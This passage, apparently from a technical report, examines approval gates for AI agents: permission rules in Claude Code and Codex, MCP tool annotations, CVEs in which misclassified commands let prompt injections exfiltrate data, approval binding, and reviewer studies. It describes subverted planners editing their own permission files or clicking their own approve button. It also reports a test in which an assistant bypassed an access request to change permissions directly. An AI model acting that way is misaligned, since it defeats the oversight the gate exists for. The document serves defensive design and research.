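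A planner that can edit those rules can give itself permission. It could change "ask before every payment" to "allow every payment" and then propose a payment, which the gate would let through without the manager's approval. This is a practical concern for coding agents, because they edit files as part of their normal work and often keep their settings in files too. Claude Code saves some permission rules inside the project folder, so it treats its settings folder as protected. Anthropic states that writes to protected paths never get automatic approval, except in sessions where the user has made available the mode that bypasses permission checks.

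An attacker can also put a settings file in a project that someone else downloads. Claude Code applies a project's shared allow rules only after the user has confirmed in a dialog that they trust the folder. Rules that deny access or require a prompt apply immediately, since they can only restrict the agent further.

It is safer to store the most important settings where the planner cannot change them. Administrators can give Claude Code managed settings that neither users nor projects can override, apart from a few security-sensitive keys. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar settings file for Codex, which the company uses internally to prevent Codex from running without a sandbox.

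Add-ons need the same care. Claude Code users can install add-ons, called mods, that take part in permission decisions. If the computer has no managed settings and the user isn't logged in through a Team or Enterprise account, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would refuse. An add-on with this power is part of the trusted computing base, even if the user doesn't think of it as part of the gate.

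### Claude Code, Codex and the Model Context Protocol

Claude Code and Codex both combine a sandbox with rules about when to ask for approval, but their documented defaults differ.

| | Claude Code | Codex on a local computer |
|---|---|---|
| When it asks | Depends on rules for each tool or command, and on the permission mode | Depends on one of three policies: ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask before leaving the sandbox, or never ask |
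| Sandbox | Optional; covers shell commands | On by default |
| Files | The sandbox lets commands write in the working folder and read most of the computer | Writes only in the active workspace |
| Network | The sandbox allows approved domains and asks about new ones | Off by default |
| Least restricted mode | Skips permission prompts; Anthropic advises using it only in an isolated environment | No sandbox and no approval prompts |

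Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require a prompt, then allow rules, and the first match decides. A narrow allow rule therefore can't create an exception to a broad deny rule. If an administrator denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service, a user can't re-enable the one that lists stored files. This order makes the rules less flexible but easier to reason about.

Rules for shell commands have a more basic limit because they match the text of a command. Anthropic states that they are not a security boundary around the program, since the same program can run in a form that the rule doesn't match. It directs users who need a firm restriction to the sandbox.

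With its usual local settings, the sandbox in OpenAI's Codex lets the agent read files, make edits and run commands inside the workspace without asking. The agent must request approval to edit files elsewhere or to run a command that needs the network. In auto-review mode, a second agent handles eligible requests instead of the user, but the sandbox stays the same. Codex can also ask before calling a connected app's tool if the tool is labelled as having side effects, so this prompt depends on the label being accurate.

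Turning on Claude Code's sandbox makes the two products more alike. By default, sandboxed shell commands run without a prompt, even if a rule requires approval for all shell commands. A more specific rule, such as one that requires approval before publishing code, still applies. In both products, people receive fewer prompts because most actions inside the boundary need no approval. Without approval, a subverted planner can therefore damage any file it can write to there.

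Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not its built-in file tools, which rely on the permission rules, or its computer-use feature, which controls applications on the user's actual desktop. Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process inside a container or similar environment to put the file tools and connected tool servers behind a single operating-system boundary. The network checkpoint allows or blocks connections based on the name of the requested site and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so data could still leak through an allowed site as broad as GitHub.

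Many agents also get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs to describe tools and for agents to call them. The June 2025 version of its specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. According to the same specification, the protocol can't enforce its security principles. An agent can therefore exchange valid MCP messages without an approval gate, so the developer of the application that runs the agent has to build one. Claude Code applies the same deny, ask and allow rules to MCP tool calls as to other calls. Developers can also mark an MCP tool as requiring user interaction, and Claude Code then asks the user even if an automated check has approved the call.

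## Deciding which actions need approval, and what a wrong label costs

Somebody has to decide for every tool, including tools from outside suppliers, whether the gate should hold its calls for approval. A tool is misclassified if it can cause an effect that should need approval but they treat it as harmless, so the gate lets it run without approval.

### Five ways to sort the same call

Suppose the invoice assistant's planner proposes saving a note that lists what each client owes. The note would go in a folder named Statements. Every evening, a separate program emails that folder's new files to all the clients. Whether the gate stops the note depends on how the company sorts actions.

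| What the gate sorts by | Example of a rule | What happens to the note |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Notes run freely; payments and emails need approval | It runs |
| Arguments | Notes longer than 2,000 characters need approval | It runs if it is short |
| Resource touched | Any change to the Statements folder needs approval | It waits |
| Reversibility and impact | Harmful actions that nobody can undo need approval | It waits, if the person who labelled the tool knew about the evening email |
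| Consequence in plain words | Sending or publishing information needs approval | It waits, on the same condition |

Sorting actions by tool name takes the least work, because a person can go through the list of tools once. But a name is just a word the developer chose, and different tools may share it. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, two connected servers may each offer a tool named "search", so a rule has to identify the server as well. The specification advises against using the server's own name for this, since another server may have the same one.

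Rules based on a tool call's arguments can let a £40 payment through and hold a £4,000 one. They work well when the effect depends on fields that a program can check. They are harder to apply to a tool that runs a database query, one of the specification's examples, because the whole query is in one text field. A query can read a single invoice or delete all of them, and the gate would have to interpret the text to find out which.

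A rule on a resource covers a particular file, account or website, whichever tool the planner uses. An argument rule for the note tool could also name the Statements folder, but it wouldn't apply if the planner wrote to the folder with a different tool. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that applies its rules to file paths, so a rule covers every command that tries to open the file. Someone still has to know which resources matter, because nothing about the Statements folder itself shows that its contents are emailed to clients.

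*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would cause. Its gate blocks actions that match a deny rule, runs those that match an allow rule and sends the rest to a person. Whether an action can be undone often depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file, for example, is a much more serious problem when no backup exists. Zhong and colleagues examined public reports of agents misusing files. Among those with a known outcome, recovery was easy in 31%, took substantial effort in 29% and was wholly or partly impossible in 40%.

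In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) bases permission rules on consequences that people without a software background can recognise: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. One rule can then cover tools from many suppliers, whatever the tools are called. But the categories are broad, so a rule that allows the payment to the printing firm would also allow a payment to a stranger. In Yan's user study, most of the rules participants chose just told the system to ask each time.

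Many products combine several of these schemes, so a call may match more than one rule. Yan's program then applies the strictest of them, which limits the damage from a single rule that is too permissive.

### Why the two kinds of error differ

If someone marks a harmless tool as dangerous, the office manager gets an unnecessary prompt, can see the mistake, and can ask for a correction. No one would notice a dangerous tool marked as harmless, because calls to it run without a prompt and the log records them as permitted.

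Suppose the company treats a database tool as read-only because the assistant uses it to look up invoices, but the tool can also update records. A well-behaved planner might use it for months without changing anything, but a subverted one could immediately replace the printing firm's account number with the attacker's. The manager would later approve a payment to the attacker because the account number matched the company's records.

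Let *E*(*T*) be the set of effects that a tool *T* can have when the planner may choose any arguments, and let *U* be the set of ungated tools. Without any approval, a subverted planner can cause at least every effect in

> ⋃ *E*(*T*), taken over all *T* in *U*.

A single wrong label adds all of *E*(*T*) to this set, so a label has to be right for the worst call the planner could make. Normal use of the tool and tests with a well-behaved planner are poor guides to whether it is.

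This asymmetry justifies labelling a tool as dangerous when in doubt, but only up to a point, because unnecessary prompts also weaken security. Huang and Zhou warn of approval fatigue, in which people begin to approve by reflex. A reviewer can also switch the gate off. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 80 involved automatic approval. In one case, a user turned off deletion protection in the coding agent Cursor so that it could remove duplicate files, and Cursor later deleted 90% of the project.

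### Commands that a gate wrongly treated as safe

Coding agents run so many commands that approving each one would be tiresome. Developers therefore let commands run without approval if a program classifies them as safe, for instance because they only read files. Official advisories describe several cases in which the classification was wrong.

*CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, reports that versions of Claude Code before 1.0.4 had an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands", so too many commands could run without confirmation. An attacker who could get text into the planner's context could make the agent read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user for approval.

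Even when a list of safe commands is correct, the program that applies it can also misread a command. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), which OpenAI filed in a public catalogue of software flaws, describes how Codex's safety check interpreted certain commands differently from the shell that ran them. The check classed them as safe, so a command that wrote to files could run without approval. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) describes parsing errors in Claude Code that let commands pass its read-only check and run arbitrary code. OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed these flaws.

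In each case, the product had a working prompt and a user who could have refused, but the prompt never appeared because the command was wrongly labeled safe. The code that decides which commands are safe is therefore part of the trusted computing base. The Codex record also shows the value of a second barrier that doesn't depend on labels. The flaw left the sandbox on, and on macOS and Linux the default sandbox could still prevent the command from writing outside the permitted locations.

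### Why general-purpose tools resist labels

No fixed label suits a shell or an interpreter, because it runs whatever code it receives. Labeling it "harmless" is wrong because *E*(*T*) includes almost everything the computer can do, and labeling it "dangerous" requires approval for every trivial command.

Developers try to solve this by labelling individual commands. Zhong and colleagues counted the default rules for shell commands in six products. Claude Code has about 150, VS Code Copilot 122, Codex 120, Gemini CLI 75 and OpenCode 10, while Cursor has none. Copilot's rules take up 5,600 lines of code and Codex's 4,700.

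Rules of this kind miss other commands that have the same effect. They can also misjudge the command that they name, because its effect depends on the state of the computer as well as on its text. If *c* is the text of the command and *s* is the state of the computer, including its files and installed programs, then

> effect = *f*(*c*, *s*).

A rule based only on the command *c* must assign it the same label in every state *s*. If the command is harmless in one state and harmful in another, that label will be wrong in one of them. A coding agent changes *s* every time it edits a file.

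Build commands, which turn source code into a finished program, show the difficulty. Developers run them all day. Zhong and colleagues describe a project that depends on a malicious third-party package. When the agent builds the project, a script in the package reads the user's private login key and changes the shell's settings. The developer would type the same command to build a safe project, so neither a filter nor a person reading the prompt could detect the problem from the command's text.

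Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports on 13 agent products, covering February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe incidents with confirmed harm, 49 describe demonstrated attacks and 83 describe weaknesses without demonstrated harm. In 77 of the 290 reports, an agent could use the shell to do something that the rules for its built-in file tools forbade. In 52, a command filter failed because it checked the text of a command instead of its effect. Since people chose what to report, these counts show that the failures occur in practice but not how often.

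One response is to control the effects directly, which YoloFS does for files. It asks the user before a program opens a sensitive file and holds all changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect the changes from each command and undo them, but it can't make them permanent. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and needed less input from the user.

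This makes sorting actions easier because deleting a file becomes reversible and no longer needs approval in advance. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS has to block it or ask first. A file system also can't undo a payment or an email.

### Can a language model assign the labels?

An agent may have hundreds of tools, and new ones can appear while it is running, so Yan tested whether a language model could label them. Yan's program, the mapper, gives the model each tool's name, description and list of arguments. The model then assigns labels for what the tool can do, how sensitive its data is and whether it affects anyone besides the user. The program stores these labels and applies the user's rules whenever the planner calls the tool.

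Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and selected 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled each of the 120 independently and mostly agreed. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions, then froze the instructions and tested the mapper on the other 100. It assigned exactly the same set of action labels as the people for 69.0% of these tools, and the same main action for 90.0%.

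The stricter figure matters more for a gate. For example, a calendar tool may mainly create events but also send invitations. If the mapper assigns "create" and misses "send", it has the main action right, but a rule against sending won't apply to the tool.

The language model did better than three simpler methods across the full set of 120 tools. Its score is slightly inflated because the set includes the 20 tools that Yan used to refine the instructions.

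| Method | Exact set of actions | Main action |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Matching keywords such as "delete" | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Broad read, write and administrator levels | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Copying the labels of the tool with the most similar text | 43.3% | 45.8% |

To see how these errors would affect a gate, Yan simulated a rule that bans each type of action. The mapper failed to stop 14% of the tools that a ban should have covered, and stopped 4% of the tools that it shouldn't have covered. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced missed tools to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The improvement was small because the model was usually confident even when it was wrong. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence level that triggered a referral.

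Because an attacker may need only one ungated tool, a 14% miss rate per tool can mean a much higher risk for the whole agent. If each dangerous tool independently had a 14% chance of being missed, an agent with ten of them would have a 1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 78% chance of having at least one ungated. At 11%, the chance would still be about 69%. Yan deliberately chose difficult tools, so the miss rate might be lower for a more typical collection.

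The labels also varied between runs. Yan had the mapper classify 10 difficult and 10 clear tools ten times each. Each clear tool received the same labels every time, but 5 of the 10 difficult ones received different action labels in different runs. The program stores a label for later use, so chance may determine whether an ambiguous tool needs approval.

All these scores measure agreement about what a tool's description implies. The three people did not run the tools or read their source code. If a note-taking tool secretly emailed a copy of every note to its developer, the people and the mapper could agree that it only creates notes, and the test would count this as a success. Yan also didn't test misleading descriptions or ones containing a prompt injection aimed at the mapper, which is a language model reading text from a possibly hostile source. Yan concludes that the mapper isn't reliable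 enough to be a security boundary on its own. It may still be useful for drafting labels for a person to check.

### Tools that describe their own risks

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets developers use annotations to declare how risky their tools are. In a March blog post, the protocol's maintainers explain the four annotations that describe a tool's behaviour (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

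| Annotation | What it indicates | Assumed answer if there is no annotation |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change its environment | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | No |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with systems or people outside a closed setting | Yes |

The defaults are cautious, so an agent that follows them treats a tool without annotations as potentially destructive. But many servers provide no annotations, and applications differ in how strictly they follow the defaults.

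The current specification requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a hostile server can label a tool as read-only and have it delete files. The Model Context Protocol's C# library documentation, *Class ToolAnnotations*, goes further and advises applications never to base tool-use decisions on annotations from an untrusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, questioned what an application could do with a flag it couldn't trust.

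The gate can require approval when an untrusted server labels its tool destructive, because a false label only adds an unnecessary prompt. It should ignore any label that would remove a prompt, since a false one could let a destructive action run without approval.

A company that runs its own servers has good reason to rely on their annotations, but someone who has installed an unknown server from the internet does not. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, most applications treat every installed server as trusted.

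Even a truthful annotation can lead a gate to allow a harmful action. The invoice assistant's web-fetching tool changes nothing, so its developer could accurately mark it as read-only. The maintainers give the example that an application might skip the confirmation dialog for a tool with that annotation. But fetching a page can still leak data through the page's address, so a gate also needs to check `openWorldHint`, which indicates whether the tool reaches the outside world.

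The maintainers say that annotations enforce nothing, and that a firm guarantee against data leaks requires network controls or a sandbox. They also point out that the risk of a tool for searching emails depends on the agent's other tools.

### What better labelling costs

Default deny protects against forgotten and newly added tools, but it causes extra prompts until someone has reviewed them. It does not help when an existing label is wrong, as in the Claude Code and Codex advisories.

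Argument schemas limit what a tool can do. A schema defines the fields a request may contain and the values they may take. The company could require the payment tool to accept a supplier number from an approved list instead of an arbitrary account number. The planner could then propose payments only to listed suppliers, and someone in the company would have to add each new supplier before the assistant could pay it. Schemas should also reject unexpected fields, since a reviewer may not have considered what those fields could do. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends rejecting them for tools that take no arguments.

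The gate has to do its own check of inputs against the schema. The specification requires servers to validate their inputs, but a gate can't rely on an untrusted server to do so. Schema validation can't establish whether the contents of a free-text field, such as the body of an email, are acceptable.

Developers can also replace a general tool with several narrow ones. A tool that looks up one invoice by its number can do much less than one that runs any database query, so a single label can be right for every call. But someone has to build each tool, and the agent can't do anything the developers didn't anticipate. Zhong and colleagues note that coding agents use the shell because their built-in tools cover only a fixed set of operations. Some recent designs give the agent only a shell, which makes the agent more flexible but its actions much harder to label. More tools also mean more labels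 to maintain. Huang and Zhou warn that a very fine classification becomes a burden, while a coarse one blocks safe actions.

Labels go out of date when tools change. A supplier might update its address-lookup tool so that it also uploads new addresses to the supplier's website, which would make the old "harmless" label wrong. The MCP specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time. Servers that support change notifications should send them to applications that have asked for them, but the specification doesn't strictly require this, so a gate shouldn't wait for a notification. It can instead store a fingerprint of each tool's name, description and schema at the time of review, and require approval again if any of them changes. Frequent updates would then lead to frequent reviews, including many for spelling corrections.

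Annotations may also become harder to review. A Model Context Protocol interest group is discussing whether to add annotations that can change from one call to the next. A person could no longer approve such annotations once in advance.

A fingerprint of the definition also can't detect a change in the code behind it. If the tool runs on the company's own computer, the company can keep the version it reviewed and delay updates, including security fixes, until someone has checked them. If the tool runs on the supplier's server, the supplier can change what the tool does without changing its name, description or schema. The company then has to limit the damage by restricting which data and credentials the tool receives.

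## Tying each approval to one exact action

At an approval gate, the office manager can approve a tool, which lets the assistant send email in general, or a call, which lets it send one particular email. A call is the tool together with all its arguments. The executor can correctly check for either kind of approval, but a subverted planner can do far more with an approved tool than with an approved call.

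### Approving a tool and approving a call

Brijesh Dongol models both kinds of approval in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, the source of the earlier example in which an injected call uses Alice's approval to send her private data. In the tool-approval version, the gate records only whether an approval is outstanding and doesn't check the call's arguments. The approval therefore limits how many messages go out but not which ones, and the first call uses it up. The attack works if the model follows the instructions in the attacker's email after Alice has approved her reply but before the agent sends it.

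In the call-approval version, the gate stores the approved reply *r* itself. It allows a call only if the text to be sent equals *r*, and then deletes *r*. If the injected call would send private data *s* that differs from *r*, the gate blocks it, and Alice's reply goes out later. If *s* equals *r*, the gate allows the injected call, which sends the text Alice approved, and blocks the agent's later attempt to send it again. In both cases, the recipient gets one message containing *r*.

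The message does arrive one step earlier when *s* equals *r*, so an attacker who can time the agent's steps learns whether the private data matches the reply. Suppose Alice's reply is "Tuesday at 3" and the private data is the time of her medical appointment. The attacker could find out whether the appointment is on Tuesday at 3, but if it isn't, they wouldn't learn when it is. This is a small leak compared with sending the data itself, and many attackers couldn't measure the timing difference.

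Dongol proves that, apart from timing, call approval reveals nothing that the task wouldn't reveal anyway, and that every approved reply eventually goes out. The proof assumes that a trusted planner fixed the plan before reading any untrusted text, that injections only trigger sending calls, and that the model eventually stops obeying them. A subverted planner breaks these assumptions and could, for example, withhold Alice's reply. It still can't send a different reply, because the gate compares the text with *r* regardless of who proposed it.

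### What an approval has to record

Approving exact arguments isn't enough if their meaning can change. Zheng and Yang give the example of a payment of 5,000 to "merchant 9", an alias for a bank account. A policy check approves the payment, and another component, the adapter, then looks up the alias. A compromised adapter returns the attacker's account. The tool, the amount and the adapter's signature all look right. If the system issues its permit to pay after the lookup, the permit matches the attacker's payment exactly.

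The simplest remedy is to look up the account before asking for approval, as the invoice assistant's gate does. Some systems can't do this, for instance because only a later component has access to the directory. In that case, Zheng and Yang require a statement, signed by a trusted directory, that links the approved alias to the account. The adapter can't produce this statement itself. If the directory is wrong, though, the money goes to the wrong account even when the approval and the signed statement are both valid.

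The destination is one of seven things an approval needs to fix. The table shows what could happen to the £1,840 payment to the printing firm if the approval left one of them open.

| What the approval fixes | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Action | An approval to pay the firm also lets the planner change the firm's saved bank details |
| Arguments | The amount becomes £9,840, which is still below the company's £10,000 limit |
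| Destination | The firm's alias leads to the attacker's account by the time the money moves |
| Principal (whoever the action is for) | Another department's agent uses the manager's approval |
| Policy version | The company suspends the supplier, but the payment goes ahead under the old rules |
| Expiry | The planner saves the approval and uses it months later, when the firm has closed the account |
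| Single use | The firm is paid twice |

Let an approval be a record (*h*, *p*, *v*, *x*, *n*). Here *h* is a digital fingerprint of the complete action, including its arguments and the resolved destination, *p* is the principal, *v* is the policy version, *x* is the expiry time and *n* is a number that no other approval has. The executor may run action *a* for principal *q* at time *t* only if

> *H*(*a*) = *h*, *q* = *p*, *V*(*t*) = *v*, *t* < *x* and *n* ∉ *U*,

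where *H* computes the fingerprint, *V*(*t*) is the policy version in force at time *t*, and *U* is the set of numbers already used. It adds *n* to *U* before it acts.

The permits in Zheng and Yang's system, Continuity, contain all of these and a few more, such as the task and which executor may accept the permit. They also include a retry key like the one in Guarded Commits, because a unique number doesn't stop the planner from obtaining a fresh permit for the same payment. If two permits share a retry key, the executor returns the earlier result instead of paying again.

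Each binding also makes the approval easier to invalidate by accident. Under the policy condition above, any new version of the company's policy voids every outstanding approval, even if the change only concerns travel expenses. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026), a paper on automating company reviews, notes that a new policy may justify a different decision without making the earlier one inconsistent. The record therefore has to identify the policy, the state of the source material and the reviewer's mandate.

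### How Continuity performed, and what the numbers mean

Continuity, which Zheng and Yang published in September 2026 through their security company ZAST.AI, checks the chain from the original authority to the effect. A signed grant states who the agent acts for, which tools it may use and limits such as a maximum amount. A value from an untrusted document, such as the total on an invoice, needs a signed release that permits that exact value in one field. Each component then signs a record of what it changed. If the chain is valid, a verifier issues a one-use permit, which the executor checks again immediately before acting.

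The test suite contains 32 classes of fault, including grants from an untrusted issuer, substituted recipients, expired releases and replayed permits. Zheng and Yang created 20 variations of each fault in each of the four areas described earlier, for a total of 2,560 attacks. They compared Continuity with six less complete designs of their own.

| Design | Attacks that caused a harmful effect | Fault cases stopped, out of 128 |
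|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100% | 0 |
| List of allowed tools | 100% | 0 |
| Policy check before the adapter | 96.9% | 4 |
| Policy check that also tracks where values came from | 84.4% | 20 |
| Permit for the exact final action | 81.3% | 24 |
| Policy check and permit for the exact final action | 65.6% | 44 |
| Continuity | 0% | 128 |

The design with a 65.6% failure rate has the two checks an engineer would probably think of first. It checks the policy before the adapter runs and ties the permit to the exact action after the adapter has run. But it doesn't check that the final action follows from the one the policy check approved, so the attack on the payee alias succeeds. Continuity also completed all 700 legitimate tasks, each involving an alias lookup, so it didn't achieve its result by blocking every change.

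These percentages don't estimate how often a real attack would succeed. The 20 variations use different names, amounts and keys but contain the same fault, so a design stops either all of them or none. The 65.6% figure is 84 unstopped cases out of 128. If Zheng and Yang had included more kinds of replay and fewer kinds of tampering by adapters, the same design would have scored better.

The zero successes in 2,560 attacks also can't be used to estimate how often real attacks would succeed, because the people who wrote the defence also chose the faults. Zheng and Yang report no confidence intervals for this reason and say the suite isn't exhaustive. The usual statistical bound, a true success rate below about 0.12% with 95% confidence, would apply only if the attacks were independent samples of what real attackers do. A conformance suite can show that a program does what its designers intended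 in the cases they thought of, which is useful for catching regressions and missing checks. The tests involved no language model, no real payment service and no person who might approve the wrong thing.

### When the facts change after approval

Suppose the manager approves the printing firm's payment at 10:00, a colleague cancels the order at 10:10, and the executor makes the payment at 10:20. The payment is exactly what the manager approved, but the reason for making it is gone. An approval can fix the contents of an action, but circumstances can still change before the executor carries it out.

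In Salas's design, the agent supplies a list of the facts, policies and software components that its proposal depends on, and a central service checks the proposal against their current state. If something relevant has changed, the service rejects the proposal as stale and the agent starts again from up-to-date information, while the rest of the work can continue. In Salas's small local test, the company withdrew one of the models that its agents were using. The service refused all eight affected tasks, which then reran with a replacement model and took effect once each, while eight unaffected tasks kept their original model.

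Rerunning is safe, but the agent may lose hours of work, and if the new proposal differs from the old one, exact binding requires the manager to approve it again. The service also can't detect a change in anything the agent left off its list. Once the service has accepted a proposal, later changes don't withdraw it, so a short gap remains before the effect, although it no longer includes the hours the agent spent working.

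Rejecting everything that might be stale wastes work when the change doesn't matter. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this waste in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using 16 operations on computer infrastructure, such as deleting files and granting roles. They altered the database between the agent reading a record and trying to change it. Some alterations made the action unsafe, but others, such as an update to an audit field, were harmless.

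| Check before the action | Trials with an unsafe result | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check the record, then act in a separate step | 45.5% | 0% |
| Refuse if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Refuse if the record's version number has changed | 0% | 80% |
| Check the action's own conditions while acting | 0% | 0% |
| Check permission in another system, then act | 9.1% | 0% |

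The best-performing check is atomic: the database tests the conditions and makes the change in one indivisible step. For the invoice assistant, the conditions might be that the order is still open, the supplier is still approved and nobody has paid the invoice. A new phone number in the supplier's record wouldn't block the payment.

Checking first and acting afterwards was no better than not checking at all, because the researchers placed every change in the gap between the two steps. When changes arrived at random times, the same method produced unsafe results in at most 0.2% of attempts. Accidental changes will rarely fall in such a small gap, but an attacker who can influence the timing might hit it more often, so the test with deliberately timed changes is more relevant to a security gate. The researchers also chose the mixture of harmful and harmless changes, which largely determines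 the percentages.

The last row of the table poses a problem for approval gates, which often store approvals in one system and carry out actions in another. Someone can withdraw permission after the check but before the action. Zheng and colleagues suggest binding the decision to the effect, for example with a token that the system making the change must verify.

An atomic check catches only the hazards its conditions cover. The researchers tried five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, and the check let all five through in every trial. In one of them, the agent granted someone a role after the approval for it had expired. The condition required the approval's status to be "approved", which it still was, but didn't test for expiry. A check on the record's version number caught this case because the test marked the expiry by changing the record. If an approval reaches a stored expiry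 date, nothing in the record changes, so a version check would miss it too.

Adding the missing condition may not be enough. In another hazard, an agent deletes a file that a new job has just started to use. The researchers added a check that no job was using the file, but when the deletion and the job's start overlapped, the database ran the check on a slightly older view of its data and deleted the file in all 100 trials. The deletions stopped only when both operations had to take the same lock first.

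The explanation an agent gets for a refusal also affects what it does next. When Zheng and colleagues told models only that a version number had changed and showed them a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of refusals. When the message named the failed condition and gave its current value, they retried it after 1.6%. A subverted planner would ignore the message, but an ordinary one would send the manager fewer pointless requests. Dongol cautions that refusals shouldn't reveal the refused call's arguments to outsiders, since these may contain private data.

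### Guarded Commits and the reuse of old approvals

Guarded Commits, the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, stores each approval in a ledger to which the system can add records but whose old records it can't alter. Before an irreversible action, the executor checks four conditions:

- The agent's actual path through its plan included the required kind of approval.
- The reviewer decided under the policy version, and with the view of the ledger, that the system fixed at the start of the transaction.
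- The content about to take effect has the same fingerprint as the approved content. If the reviewer edited it, the record contains fingerprints of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result may run.
- If the decision reuses an earlier approval or comes from an automatic rule, it has passed further checks and has its own new record.

Common products cover only part of this. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, GitHub can tie an approval to a particular state of the code but not to the evidence the reviewer saw. The permission prompts in Claude Code and Cursor leave no approval record for an executor to check later.

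Unlike the other designs, Guarded Commits compares the approval with the policy version fixed at the start, so a rule that changes halfway through a transaction apparently applies only to the next one. Continuity's executor checks a permit against the current policy, and Salas's service rejects work if a relevant policy has changed. Fixing the version makes it easier to reconstruct why an action was allowed, but suits a slow-moving publishing workflow better than a payment to a supplier that the company has just suspended. None of the four conditions checks outside facts, such as whether an order is still open, unless the developers build that check into the plan.

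As an exception to single use, the design lets the system reuse a reviewer's earlier decision on an equivalent case under the same policy, provided that the reviewer's authority is still valid. To estimate how much work this might save, Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed old records of human decisions in order and reused an earlier decision when the recorded context matched.

| Records | Reviews skipped | Decisions that differed from the person's, as a share of all cases |
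|---|---|---|
| Code review | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Translation | 16.8% | 5.3% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 27.6% |

For writing suggestions, about 38% of the reused decisions differed from what the person had decided. The recorded context may have omitted something that mattered to the writer, or people may be inconsistent about wording. Either explanation is a reason for caution about applying one approval to many payments. Reuse was safer in code review, but almost no cases were identical, so it saved very little work. The records also contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so a real system would have to refuse some of these reuses.

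The other tests checked narrower parts of the design. The program that looks for missing approvals classified all 999 artificial plans correctly, and all 252,386 records with stored content reproduced the right fingerprint. The researchers wrote the plans and inserted the faults themselves, so these results, like those for Continuity, show that the code follows its specification but don't measure how well it resists an attacker.

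### Who may create an approval

A planner's claim that the manager has approved a payment has no effect, because the gate checks only its own records. Continuity's verifier ignores the planner's explanations, and Bindschaedler and colleagues don't let the model report which path it took through the plan, since it could claim to have passed an approval step it had skipped.

The same caution applies to the technical values inside a check. Zheng and colleagues tested a version check that compared the record with the version number in the model's own proposal. Without any attack, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change, because models sometimes wrote the wrong number and it happened to match the record's new version. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a version other than the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to an unsafe change. When the software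 used the number it had recorded itself, there were no unsafe changes. A subverted planner could deliberately pass a check that relies on the model's number if it could find out or guess the current version.

Digital signatures make forgery harder, but a valid signature only shows which key signed the record. In Continuity, the verifier also checks whether the key's owner has the role needed to sign that record. The adapter can use its key to sign its own lookups, but not to sign a grant of authority. When Zheng and Yang removed the checks on the original grant, 16 of the 128 fault cases became possible again. If an attacker steals the key of someone allowed to issue grants, the later checks can't catch a grant forged with it, because they all trace authority back to that grant.

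An agent can also create a genuine approval by operating the approval screen. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion column by product leader Vivek Vuppala, argues that a confirmation means nothing if the agent can click its own approve button. The company's records would show that the manager approved the payment, using their own account and computer. This is a realistic risk for agents that control a browser or desktop where the user is already logged in.

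Vuppala describes a test, with no attacker involved, of an assistant that could request access to company data but not grant it. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. In Vuppala's recommended design, the application refuses such an attempt because only a separate executor may change permissions. After an approval, the executor takes the person, the dashboard and the level of access from the approval record instead of from the assistant.

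A logged-in session isn't sufficient evidence that a person confirmed a request if the planner can use that session, though Biometric Update considers it sufficient for routine requests. Riskier approvals should require something the agent can't supply, such as a tap on a passkey (a login credential stored on a person's device) or a live biometric check. For example, the manager could approve payments on a phone the assistant can't access. The record should also state what the manager saw on screen, and the approval should cover only that.

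## How well people judge the proposals

The office manager's tap on a passkey proves that the manager approved the payment, but not that the payment was a good idea. The guarantee's fifth assumption is that the approver judges well. Engineers can't verify this by inspecting code, so researchers have measured how often people approve proposals they should refuse.

### Four approval screens compared

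In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers were asked to approve or refuse actions proposed by an AI agent. Each made 12 decisions, 960 in all. Half of the proposals broke a restriction that the agent's user had set.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note gets the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

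Hossain and colleagues divided the volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Harmful proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
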